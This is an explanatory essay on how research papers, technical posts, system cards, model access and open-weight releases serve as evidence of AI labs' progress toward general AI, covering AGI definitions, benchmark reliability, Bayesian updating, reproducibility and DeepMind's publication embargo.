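# Research papers, technical posts and product releases as evidence of progress in AI labs

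## What AI labs disclose and what counts as progress toward general AI

An AI lab is an organisation that builds AI systems and researches how to build better ones. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the West and DeepSeek in China, all of which are companies or parts of companies. These labs build models. A model is a program whose responses depend on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most people use a model through a website or an app. Programmers use an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model on the lab's computers.

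Several labs aim to build general AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. Forecasters, investors and governments want to know how close the labs are, but almost none of them can see the labs' internal work. They depend on disclosures, meaning any information a lab makes available to outsiders about its work. Some labs disclose a great deal, while others, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., initially planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

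Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. Their developers increasingly withhold the training code, the size of the dataset and the number of weights. The survey's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, add that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

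### Description, access or a copy

The simplest way to sort disclosures is by what the outsider ends up holding.

AI labs disclose some of their work as written descriptions, including research papers, technical posts on their own sites and system cards. System cards, which labs normally issue when they release a model, cover its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. A good description may let another team rebuild the method, but it does not let anyone put a question to the model.

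Access through an API or a web product lets outsiders give a model inputs of their own choosing and see its outputs. But the weights stay on the lab's machines, so the lab can change the model or switch it off. At the time of *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from the Norwegian research institute Simula, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users worldwide to comply with an emergency US export-control directive.

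A copy is the weights themselves, which the lab puts up for download in an open-weight release. Whoever has the hardware can run the model, alter it or train it further, and the lab cannot call it back. (Even a copy is not everything. The training data and code often stay behind.)

A single result can reach the public as a paper, a technical post and a product release, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025. A lab can also give some people access to a model while others can only read about it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, and gave selected technology partners access to the model under the name Project Glasswing.

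### Four questions for any disclosure

1. Who can check it?
2. What exactly can they check?
3. What did showing it cost the lab?
4. Who chose what to show?

Simula concluded that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because some headline figures depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and proprietary evaluation methods. The figures may still be correct, but readers who accept them are trusting Anthropic.

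A model's test score usually depends partly on its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, so an outsider who confirms the score has confirmed it only for that harness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should evaluate the whole system, since labs often do not disclose its inner workings and the parts may not be separable anyway. They concede that this makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The effect can be large. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay from the Chinese technology press, cites a gap of 37 percentage points between scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same problems through different interfaces.

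Access also helps establish whether the test answers were in the model's training data, which no text can settle. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI* that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on data very similar or identical to the test. They recommend rephrasing the questions, or asking similar but distinct ones, to see whether the performance holds. Only someone who can query the model can run this check.

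A disclosure may take a lab only an afternoon to write, or it may permanently give away a trade secret. The lab mostly decides what to show, including which benchmarks to report, which rival models to compare against and when to publish. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while their reporting on safety and other responsible-AI benchmarks remains spotty. This difference seems unlikely to be due to chance. Outsiders with access to a model can make much of this choice themselves and examine whatever the system card left out, although the lab still decides which model to release.

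OpenAI recently published figures on how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, and called on other labs to do the same, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI chose this measure, and outsiders can't rerun the numbers without the models and the test text. Even with both, they could confirm only how well the models predict text, which is related to competence at a job but not the same. OpenAI probably gave up little by publishing the figures, because what rivals learn about its pace is useful to them but far less valuable than the model weights.

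### Three kinds of progress

People use "progress" to mean a new method, a more capable model, or a more useful or more widely used product, and labs often achieve one of these without the others. A truthful disclosure can therefore be evidence of a different kind of progress than its reader had in mind.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what may follow general AI, makes similar distinctions with slightly different boundaries. It treats progress in AI proper as a rise in an agent's Legg–Hutter score, which is the agent's expected performance across all computable tasks. It separates this from "research and technological progress", in which theoretical breakthroughs become widely available technology, and from societal progress, which it does not try to measure. The Legg–Hutter score is hypothetical because nobody can run a model on every computable task, so in practice people use proxies.

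The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single number as a stand-in for capability. It rates GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162, which is a big difference on this scale. But Fable 5 beat the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, by less than one point, and Epoch's ranges for the two models overlap almost completely. A model that sets a new record may therefore not be more capable than the previous record holder, though launch announcements usually make it sound as if it is.

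Methods can improve without any change at the frontier. The AI Index from Stanford HAI includes the example of a genomics model with 200 million weights that outperformed one nearly 200 times its size. The smaller model's advantage must come from its method or data. A lab can also produce a more capable model by using existing methods with more computing power, and have no new idea to report.

Higher benchmark scores don't always lead to wider use or make a model more useful. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on real computer operating systems, the success rate rose from 12% to about 66%, yet Stanford HAI still finds agent deployment in single digits across nearly all business functions. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on Epoch's index. In *AI #197*, he judged that it had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness".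 This is one reviewer's judgment of one model, but it could not have been inferred from the index.

### Does general AI have to be in use?

Judging progress toward general AI requires some idea of what general AI is, and people disagree about that in a way that bears directly on disclosure. Some definitions count a system as general AI once it has the required abilities, while others count it only once it has had effects in the world.

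OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists this alongside definitions based only on economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered that profit test. They object to it because the iPhone has generated billions in economic value but is not generally intelligent.

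The clearest case for judging abilities comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They reviewed nine existing definitions and derived six principles, the fourth of which is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". They argue that a system should qualify if it demonstrably performs the required tasks at the required level. A definition that requires a certain amount of labour substitution makes the verdict depend on legal, social, ethical and safety concerns as well as on the technology. Two identical systems could then get different verdicts because one faced a stricter regulator. They object to OpenAI's charter for the same reason, since a system has to be in use before anyone can realise its economic value. Their principle also lets testers examine dangerous skills in a sealed environment without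 releasing the system.

The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues are "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (90th), "Exceptional" (99th) and "Superhuman". A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging". They supplied no benchmark and did not specify what share of tasks a system must pass.

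"Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" at drawing, but says that in practice it might be only "Competent", because most people could not write prompts good enough to get its best work. The paper concludes that benchmarks should approximate real use rather than idealised performance. This conflicts somewhat with its own principle of judging systems by their potential, and it leaves labs room to report the results their own experts can get from a model.

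Hendrycks and colleagues take the same position on deployment and also score models against their definition. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten domains, each worth 10%, drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, a standard model in intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 points out of 10 for reasoning about novel problems, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues state explicitly that the score does not forecast automation or economic diffusion. Their website for the definition gives scores for these two models only, so the 57% dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

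The single score has been criticized, including by the people who proposed it. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the full profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. He also objects to scoring a system after testing it only once. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades competing definitions of AGI, finds that this one leaves open whether performance under prompting is enough.

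The newer DeepMind framework, by Burnell and colleagues, would report a system's percentile on each of ten cognitive faculties, with no total score. The percentiles are relative to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test items that the system cannot have seen, and for an independent third party to audit both tasks and results. They treat end-to-end tests in real settings as a complement, useful for deciding whether to deploy a system and for predicting its economic impact.

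A definition of general AI can require demonstration without requiring deployment. Morris and colleagues call for a system that demonstrably does the tasks, and Burnell and colleagues call for an outside auditor, who would need access to the system. A lab could therefore have general AI under either definition without a product or customers. But if it lets nobody test the system, outsiders have only the lab's description to rely on.

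How AGI is defined may soon matter. OpenAI executives say the company is 80% of the way to AGI and expect to have an internal AGI system before the end of 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the September launch of GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this is a claim about history, not an official declaration that AGI had been measured and the model had passed. Huxiu counts four incompatible definitions: OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by efficiency of learning, DeepMind by a cognitive profile, and Anthropic by acceleration of research. The Huxiu essay argues that this disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, but that does not follow, because people who measure different things will disagree no matter what the system can do.

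### How far a disclosure should move an estimate

A disclosure seldom settles anything. It should shift an estimate, and there is a rule for how far:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds one gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds one gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

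Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has made a real advance, which is odds of 1:4. The lab then publishes a post announcing one. If such posts appear in 60% of cases with an advance and 30% of cases without, the ratio is 60/30 = 2, so the odds rise to 2:4 and the probability to 33%. If the observer instead sees a result that an independent group has confirmed, and such results appear in 50% of cases with an advance and 5% of cases without, the ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 10:4 and the probability to about 71%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates.

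It may be easier to see with a hundred labs in that position, of which twenty have an advance.

| Evidence | Labs with an advance that show it | Labs without one that show it | Chance of an advance, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 12/36, or 33% |
| An independently confirmed result | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 10/14, or 71% |

Labs with real advances produce the confirmed result less often than the post (10 labs against 12), but the confirmed result is better evidence because labs with nothing to show rarely produce it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of how often a lab with a breakthrough would release something to how often a lab without one would release the same thing. People who ask whether a disclosure is "what you'd expect from a lab that had made a breakthrough" are considering only the first half of that ratio.

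Pieces of evidence can overlap, so multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the case. Multiplying the post's ratio of 2 by the confirmation's ratio of 10 would give odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. But if every lab with a confirmed result had also written a post, the post would add nothing once the confirmation was in, and the right answer would still be 71%. Five news stories about one system card are likewise one piece of evidence. The claim also has to stay fixed throughout, because a disclosure's likelihood ratio depends on the claim being tested. A hundred million users, for example, would be strong evidence of a useful product but weak evidence of a new method.

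### Why a costly disclosure counts for more

Cost often keeps a lab without an advance from showing the same evidence as a lab that has one. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea of costly signals to AI. These are statements or actions that carry a political, reputational or monetary price if the sender backs down or fails to make good on them. The brief describes four mechanisms. A sender can tie its hands by committing itself in public, accept sunk costs at the outset, or take on installment costs that continue into the future. It can also accept reducible costs, which fall due up front but can be offset over time through its later actions.

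CSET wrote about whether a company or a government will do what it has promised, but the mechanisms it describes carry over fairly well to whether a lab *can* do something. Releasing weights resembles a sunk cost, since the lab can't make them secret again. Running a public API resembles an installment cost, because users can catch the model failing for as long as the lab keeps it available. A post involves little of either cost, and a good-looking one is getting easier to produce. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and startup investment, starts from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 argument that signals are credible insofar as they take differential knowledge and effort to produce, and generative AI dramatically reduces that effort.

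Making a disclosure harder strengthens the evidence only if the added difficulty is greater for labs without a real advance. If the expense of a lavish launch event halved both rates in the example, from 60% and 30% to 30% and 15%, the ratio would still be 2. Letting outsiders test the model meets this condition almost automatically, because the tests could expose a lab without a real advance but pose little risk to a lab that has one.

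The same reasoning applies to the word AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived" on X three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Yet of 515 large listed US companies, only Meta has used AGI-related language about its own business in an annual report, according to a count by the investment site The Motley Fool in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*. A careless statement is more likely to bring a lawsuit in a filing than in a post. (This is not a clean test of Huang himself, because Nvidia had no annual report due between his post and the end of the count.) The word once had contractual consequences for OpenAI too, because AGI would trigger a clause in its agreement with Microsoft. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced the clause. It also reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was announcing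 AGI, he answered that the term was no longer tied to the agreement and had become more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept. He can now claim AGI without triggering the clause, which makes such a claim weaker evidence than it would have been before.

The summary of the same brief, CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, cautions that not all signals are intentional and that commercial actors may think about the costs of signaling differently from governments. A lab with a real advance has more to lose from giving away its model weights than a lab with a mediocre model, because rivals would want them more. Such a lab therefore has good reason to avoid the most convincing kind of disclosure, and many real advances will reach the public first, or only, as descriptions.

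## Research papers

Research papers are the most formal written descriptions that labs release. A paper states a claim, explains the method, presents evidence, and cites the earlier work it builds on or tries to beat, so a sceptical reader can check each part.

*Attention Is All You Need*, which eight researchers working at Google posted in June 2017, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its claim was that a network could translate better, after less training, if it no longer worked through a sentence one word at a time. Its method relied on attention alone, a calculation that sets how much weight each word gives to every other word in the sentence. The evidence included a score of 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the best earlier systems. The paper cited those systems, so readers could look them up.

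### Who has checked a paper

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before or without peer review. Servers such as arXiv and bioRxiv screen submissions, but mostly to check that they are research papers and fit the server's scope.

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which most other sciences use for discussing research. Before a conference accepts a paper, a few other researchers read it and recommend acceptance, usually while reviewing several other papers to the same deadline. Journal review is usually similar but slower, and the editor can ask for new experiments more than once.

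One piece of work can be all of these at different times, so "our paper" in a lab's announcement tells the reader very little about who has checked it. The transformer paper was a preprint for about half a year before its authors presented it at a conference. (Labs now put much of their work into posts and technical reports instead, which skip outside review altogether.)

### What reviewers catch

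Peer reviewers are researchers in the same field, usually unpaid and often anonymous. They judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the authors compared their method with strong enough alternatives, and whether the idea is new. They almost never rerun the experiments. They trust that the authors did what the paper describes and got the numbers it reports, so they are much better at catching bad arguments than false data.

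They also miss simpler things, such as references to works that don't exist, which anyone can catch by looking them up. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had such a reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in preprints and published papers to measure how often language models' inventions get into science. They chose citations because they are easy to verify.

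The rate in PubMed is still under half a percent, and PubMed covers biomedicine rather than AI. But reviewers who don't look up every reference probably don't audit the raw data either. A reviewed paper deserves more weight than a preprint with the same claim, though perhaps not much more when the claim depends on a number that only the lab could have produced.

### Sound papers that nobody can repeat

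An accurate paper can still leave out details that another team would need to get the same result. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, call a finding reproducible if independent investigators can reach the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original authors shared. They list many reasons this can fail in AI, including random variation between machines, software changes since publication, and undocumented choices about which data to use for training and which for testing. These problems matter most when a new method beats the old one by a small margin, as is often the case.

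Several researchers have tried to measure by hand how often papers can be reproduced. Collberg and Proebsting could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that came with code, and they did not check whether the results were right. Raff rewrote the algorithms of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.4%. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced 33% of papers that shared only data and 86% of those that shared both data and code.

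AI's five leading conferences now publish over 12,000 papers a year, too many for anyone to check by hand. Coakley and colleagues had a language model read all 56,800 papers from those conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each of the 52,328 that reported experiments, the model recorded whether the paper documented seven items: code, an open dataset, the data split, pseudocode, hardware, software, and experimental settings.

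| Share of experimental papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| An open dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |

This is a large improvement, and Coakley and colleagues go on to estimate what it did for reproducibility. They assume that 86% of papers with both code and open data are reproducible, and 33% of papers with open data only, as Gundersen and colleagues had found. For 2024 the sum is:

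0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The remaining 9% of papers used private data and add nothing to the total. The total matches the share of papers with both only by coincidence. The same sum for 2014 gives 28%, so reproducibility seems to have more than doubled.

The rise in sharing is well established, but the 64% reproducibility rate is a rough guess that relies on results from 22 papers. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of seven papers in one group (86%) and five of fifteen in the other (33%). With samples this small, the usual 95% intervals run from about 49% to 97% and from about 15% to 58%. Coakley and colleagues say they inferred the 64% from documentation and did not test it.

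Conferences have tried to improve reproducibility by requiring authors to fill in a checklist, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. The share of papers with open code was already rising by 4.2 percentage points a year before then, and it rose by 5.8 points a year afterwards, so the checklists can't have started the trend. The share of papers that named the hardware used had hardly changed before 2019, but then rose by 7.6 points a year. The checklists apparently get authors to report their hardware, which takes the least effort of any item on the list. It is much less clear whether they get authors to share anything they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

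Code and data are also no use without enough computing power to repeat the work. *Attention Is All You Need* reports that its larger model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which a decent university lab could manage, but no university could repeat the training of a leading model in 2026. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" that effectively excludes institutions without large computing resources from the frontier, and adds that research on proprietary models is especially hard to reproduce. Eastwood, writing for MIT's business school, summarised an earlier *Science* paper by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, which found that companies' lead in computing power and data helps them hire talent and develop the leading benchmarks.

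Few of the 56,800 conference papers describe a frontier model, so the averages in the table provide little evidence about the frontier labs. Peer-reviewed papers on leading language models are rare, and the best known is the one on DeepSeek's R1.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold systems predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and two of the lab's scientists received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs, which made it commercially valuable. DeepMind did not release the code at first, but provided a written description of the algorithm and a website where readers could run a limited number of predictions a day. Over a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal, and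 in November 2024 DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use.

The article passed peer review at *Nature*, one of the world's most selective journals, but outsiders still lacked the means to repeat the work. For its first six months, the article was harder to check than a preprint with working code would have been.

The protest gave no reason to doubt the result. Researchers could use the website to compare predictions with structures they had measured themselves, which is fairly good evidence that the system worked. But they could not examine the system to see why it worked, retrain it, or use it freely on drug molecules. These limits gave scientists who wanted to build on the work a reason to complain, but they hardly mattered to anyone who only wanted to know whether DeepMind had made progress.

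### Counting papers

Reading papers takes expertise, whereas counting them takes only a database, so people who want to compare companies often count.

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. Ioannidis is a Stanford professor known for questioning the reliability of published medical research. The study covered 317 AI unicorns (startups worth more than $1 billion) and examined whether each had led research rather than just taken part in it.

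More than half of AI unicorns (166) had published no research papers, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. The top 5% (16 companies) had 60% of the papers and 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone had 39.4% of the citations, the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii had 26.6%, and Hugging Face had 6.9%. Of the roughly 919,000 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, AI unicorns led 950.

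The study can't show how much a lack of papers should lower one's estimate of a company's progress, because it didn't measure which companies had made an advance. Many of the 166 probably sell software built on other companies' models and never meant to do research. Others may have made an advance and want to keep it secret. Loisel and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed research that circulated only inside a company or that staff published without naming their employer. They also left out posts and technical reports, where several of the leading labs publish much of their work.

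The number of papers credited to a lab can depend heavily on which sources are searched. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted research on generative AI by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. OpenAlex, an open database of research, contained no Anthropic papers, so the researchers also collected papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted 64 papers for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic.

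A high paper count can also mislead. Megvii has 53 papers with more than 200 citations and OpenAI has 30, yet few people who follow general AI would put Megvii ahead. Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 staff are researchers with five or more papers in the study's count, so the company evidently didn't need a long list of publications to build some of the strongest models in the world.

The study also found a correlation of 0.017 between a company's valuation and its number of papers, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It concludes that investors give almost no weight to a company's academic record and rely on private information or other criteria. Their disregard for papers could be a scandal, or it could equally be a sign that papers are a poor guide to what a company has.

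Citations might be a better measure than paper counts, since they depend on whether other researchers found the work useful. The five companies in Strauss and colleagues' study had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, or about 78 citations per paper, compared with about 22 for the six universities. Google DeepMind had 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined.

Citations are better evidence of which labs have shaped the field than of which lab is currently ahead, because they build up over years and can't follow rapid changes in capability. Google has a large lead in citations, and its Gemini 3 model beat all its rivals when it was released. Less than a year later, in August 2026, Fortune (2026) judged that Google's models were not competitive with the best American ones on intelligence and coding benchmarks. It also reported that Google's planned answer, Gemini 3.5 Pro,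 had missed two release dates.

Citation counts partly reflect who is citing whom. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that research funded by large technology companies has "insular citation cycles" and relies more heavily on recent work than other AI papers do. The share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, while the rest of the field has engaged more with industry-funded papers.

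Paper counts are becoming less informative because papers, like posts, are getting easier to produce. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* cites a study of over two million preprints in which the use of language models was associated with 36% to 60% more manuscripts. Polished prose used to make publication more likely, but for papers written with AI help it now makes publication less likely.

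### Ioannidis's case for publishing

Ioannidis's argument for papers is better than the one based on counts. He complains that when companies don't publish, outsiders can't tell whether their claims are true. Papers let other researchers replicate a method, test its validity and find its limits.

Ioannidis made this argument about Theranos, a startup that falsely claimed its machine could test for hundreds of diseases using a few drops of blood. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in 2014. In February 2015 he criticised it in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for "stealth" research, meaning claims that no outside scientist had reviewed. Others began to ask for proof, and the company collapsed not long afterwards (Salon, 2022).

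A lack of papers can't be strong evidence of fraud, because more than half of the AI unicorns have none and probably only a small fraction of those companies are frauds. Theranos is a frightening precedent, but it is only one company. MedCity News reported on an earlier study led by Ioannidis, which found that health-care unicorns had published 425 papers, only 34 of them highly cited. Despite its thin publication record, that group included companies working on messenger RNA, the technology behind two of the main Covid-19 vaccines a few years later. Ioannidis told MedCity News that companies can have legitimate reasons for publishing little. Protecting proprietary technology is one of them, according to the 2026 study.

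Another difference between Theranos and most AI labs is that people can use the labs' models. Someone who asks a model for a program can run it and see whether it works. This weakens Ioannidis's case, but only for tasks where the user can judge the answer. Theranos had customers too, but patients could not tell from their test results whether the machine had measured anything. Medical AI is much closer to the blood test than to the computer program, and Loisel and colleagues use medicine as their example when they warn that unverified tools could spread widely even if they are ineffective or harmful.

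### Why labs hold papers back

Even a lab that agreed with Ioannidis would have reasons not to publish. For about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. Semafor reported that ChatGPT changed this, and that leading companies began asking staff to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing. By January 2026, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, this secrecy was slowing the exchange of ideas that had helped build the field.

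Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members before they could publish. *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), Slashdot's extract of the report, quotes a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

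The rules seem to have held back unflattering results as well as valuable ones. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that the lab held back work in which Google's own models did worse, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Sada El-Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Egyptian report based on the accounts of seven current and former researchers, adds that one blocked paper had found Gemini less capable and less safe than GPT-4, and that another described security flaws in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind said that the lab does not block security research and follows responsible disclosure, giving a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. That may well explain what happened to the ChatGPT paper, but it doesn't explain why the Gemini paper was blocked.

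According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind replies that under the rules researchers learn early what they will be able to publish, which prevents wasted effort, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

How a lab selects its papers matters more than how many it publishes, even if it publishes hundreds a year. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in five of a lab's results is major, and that it publishes 90% of its minor results and 20% of its major ones. Out of 100 results, it would publish 72 minor ones and 4 major ones. A reader who knew only that a result had been published should then put the chance that it was major at about 5%, down from 20%. Readers can also examine the paper itself, but if a lab screens its papers for commercial value, outsiders have reason to suspect that it publishes only what it can share with little commercial loss. If it also screens out unflattering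 comparisons, the published ones will make its models look better than they are.

The later news from DeepMind points mostly in the same direction:

- In July 2026 The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that the lab had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects, many of them built around Gemini. Nearly a quarter had left. Scientists outside the lab were calm about it, according to Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, because the system had largely done its job and others were already carrying the work forward.
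- In August Google said it would move 90 people who assess the risks of its models out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Helen King, the vice-president who leads them, said that outside publication would remain important and would have support, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). That costs little to say, and whether the team's papers keep appearing will be better evidence.
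- In the autumn some of DeepMind's British researchers protested against a contract clause that forbids them to criticise Google for life. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, but it changed the terms only for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

Most of what outsiders know about DeepMind's publication rules comes from current and former staff. A clause like this gives them a reason to keep quiet, even though it isn't a publication rule itself.

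Secrecy may also lead some researchers to leave a lab, because their careers depend on a public record. Fortune (2026) cites data from the firm Zeki showing that DeepMind became less competitive for talent as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither is known for publishing freely. Money and better models could explain those moves just as well.

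### The transformer's slow start

The transformer paper is the usual example of what a lab loses by publishing. It is also a good case for examining what a reader can learn from a paper when it comes out.

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) described its method clearly and reported results on a standard translation test. Other teams could afford to rebuild the network and confirm that it translated well. A careful reader at the time could therefore have correctly concluded that Google had made a real advance in translation. But the results didn't show that the same design, with vastly more data and computing power, would produce systems that write programs and hold conversations. The paper did mention plans to try the design on images, audio and video, but papers often include such plans.

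Other companies showed what Google's transformer design could do. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it in 2018 (the T stands for transformer), and ChatGPT brought it to the general public at the end of 2022. Google then had to catch up with a product built on its own idea, and Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* presents the 2025 embargo as Google's attempt to prevent a repeat.

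Google's transformer paper was strong evidence that the whole field would soon become more capable, because every lab could use the design. It was much weaker evidence that Google would stay ahead, because a published method stops being its inventor's advantage once competent rivals have read it. Anyone who used the paper to predict the leading company would have picked the wrong one, at least for the first few years.

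## Technical posts, technical reports and system cards

Labs that no longer want to reveal their best methods to rivals in papers still want credit for their results, so they publish much of their work themselves in website posts, technical reports (paper-like documents released with a new model) and system cards. These documents seldom go through outside review, so readers have to assess the work themselves.

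### What makes a post technical

Research and advertising can look identical on a lab's website. In a technical post, the lab explains its method, gives the conditions of each test, reports failures as well as successes, and includes enough detail for someone else to try the same thing.

Test conditions can change a score dramatically. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 30% of the time. If the lab gives it ten independent tries at each problem and counts the best one, the score becomes 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Both scores are accurate, but a reader who sees only the 97% learns very little about the model.

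Launch announcements usually do worst on these tests. Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" gave readers nothing to test. But an announcement may also include a table of benchmark scores, and if the lab names the tests and settings, customers can repeat some of them after the release. (The scores sometimes change when they do.)

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how the company's own researchers use AI agents, does much better. Its methods appendix defines "researcher" as anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the post reports that the agents often needed human help. But the post also announces that OpenAI had met a goal it had set itself, and argues for requiring AI companies to track such progress in public. Nobody outside the company has the usage records behind the charts.

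Specific figures let readers calculate things a lab did not state, which they could not do from a phrase like "a significant share of our compute". On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Together, these figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total at the start of that week, a share OpenAI did not give.

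System cards contain some of the most careful measurements that labs publish, but often only as charts. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic plotted its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated how much progress had sped up. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, shows how much the estimate depends on where the new trend starts. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the trend starts with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) if it starts with Opus 4.6.

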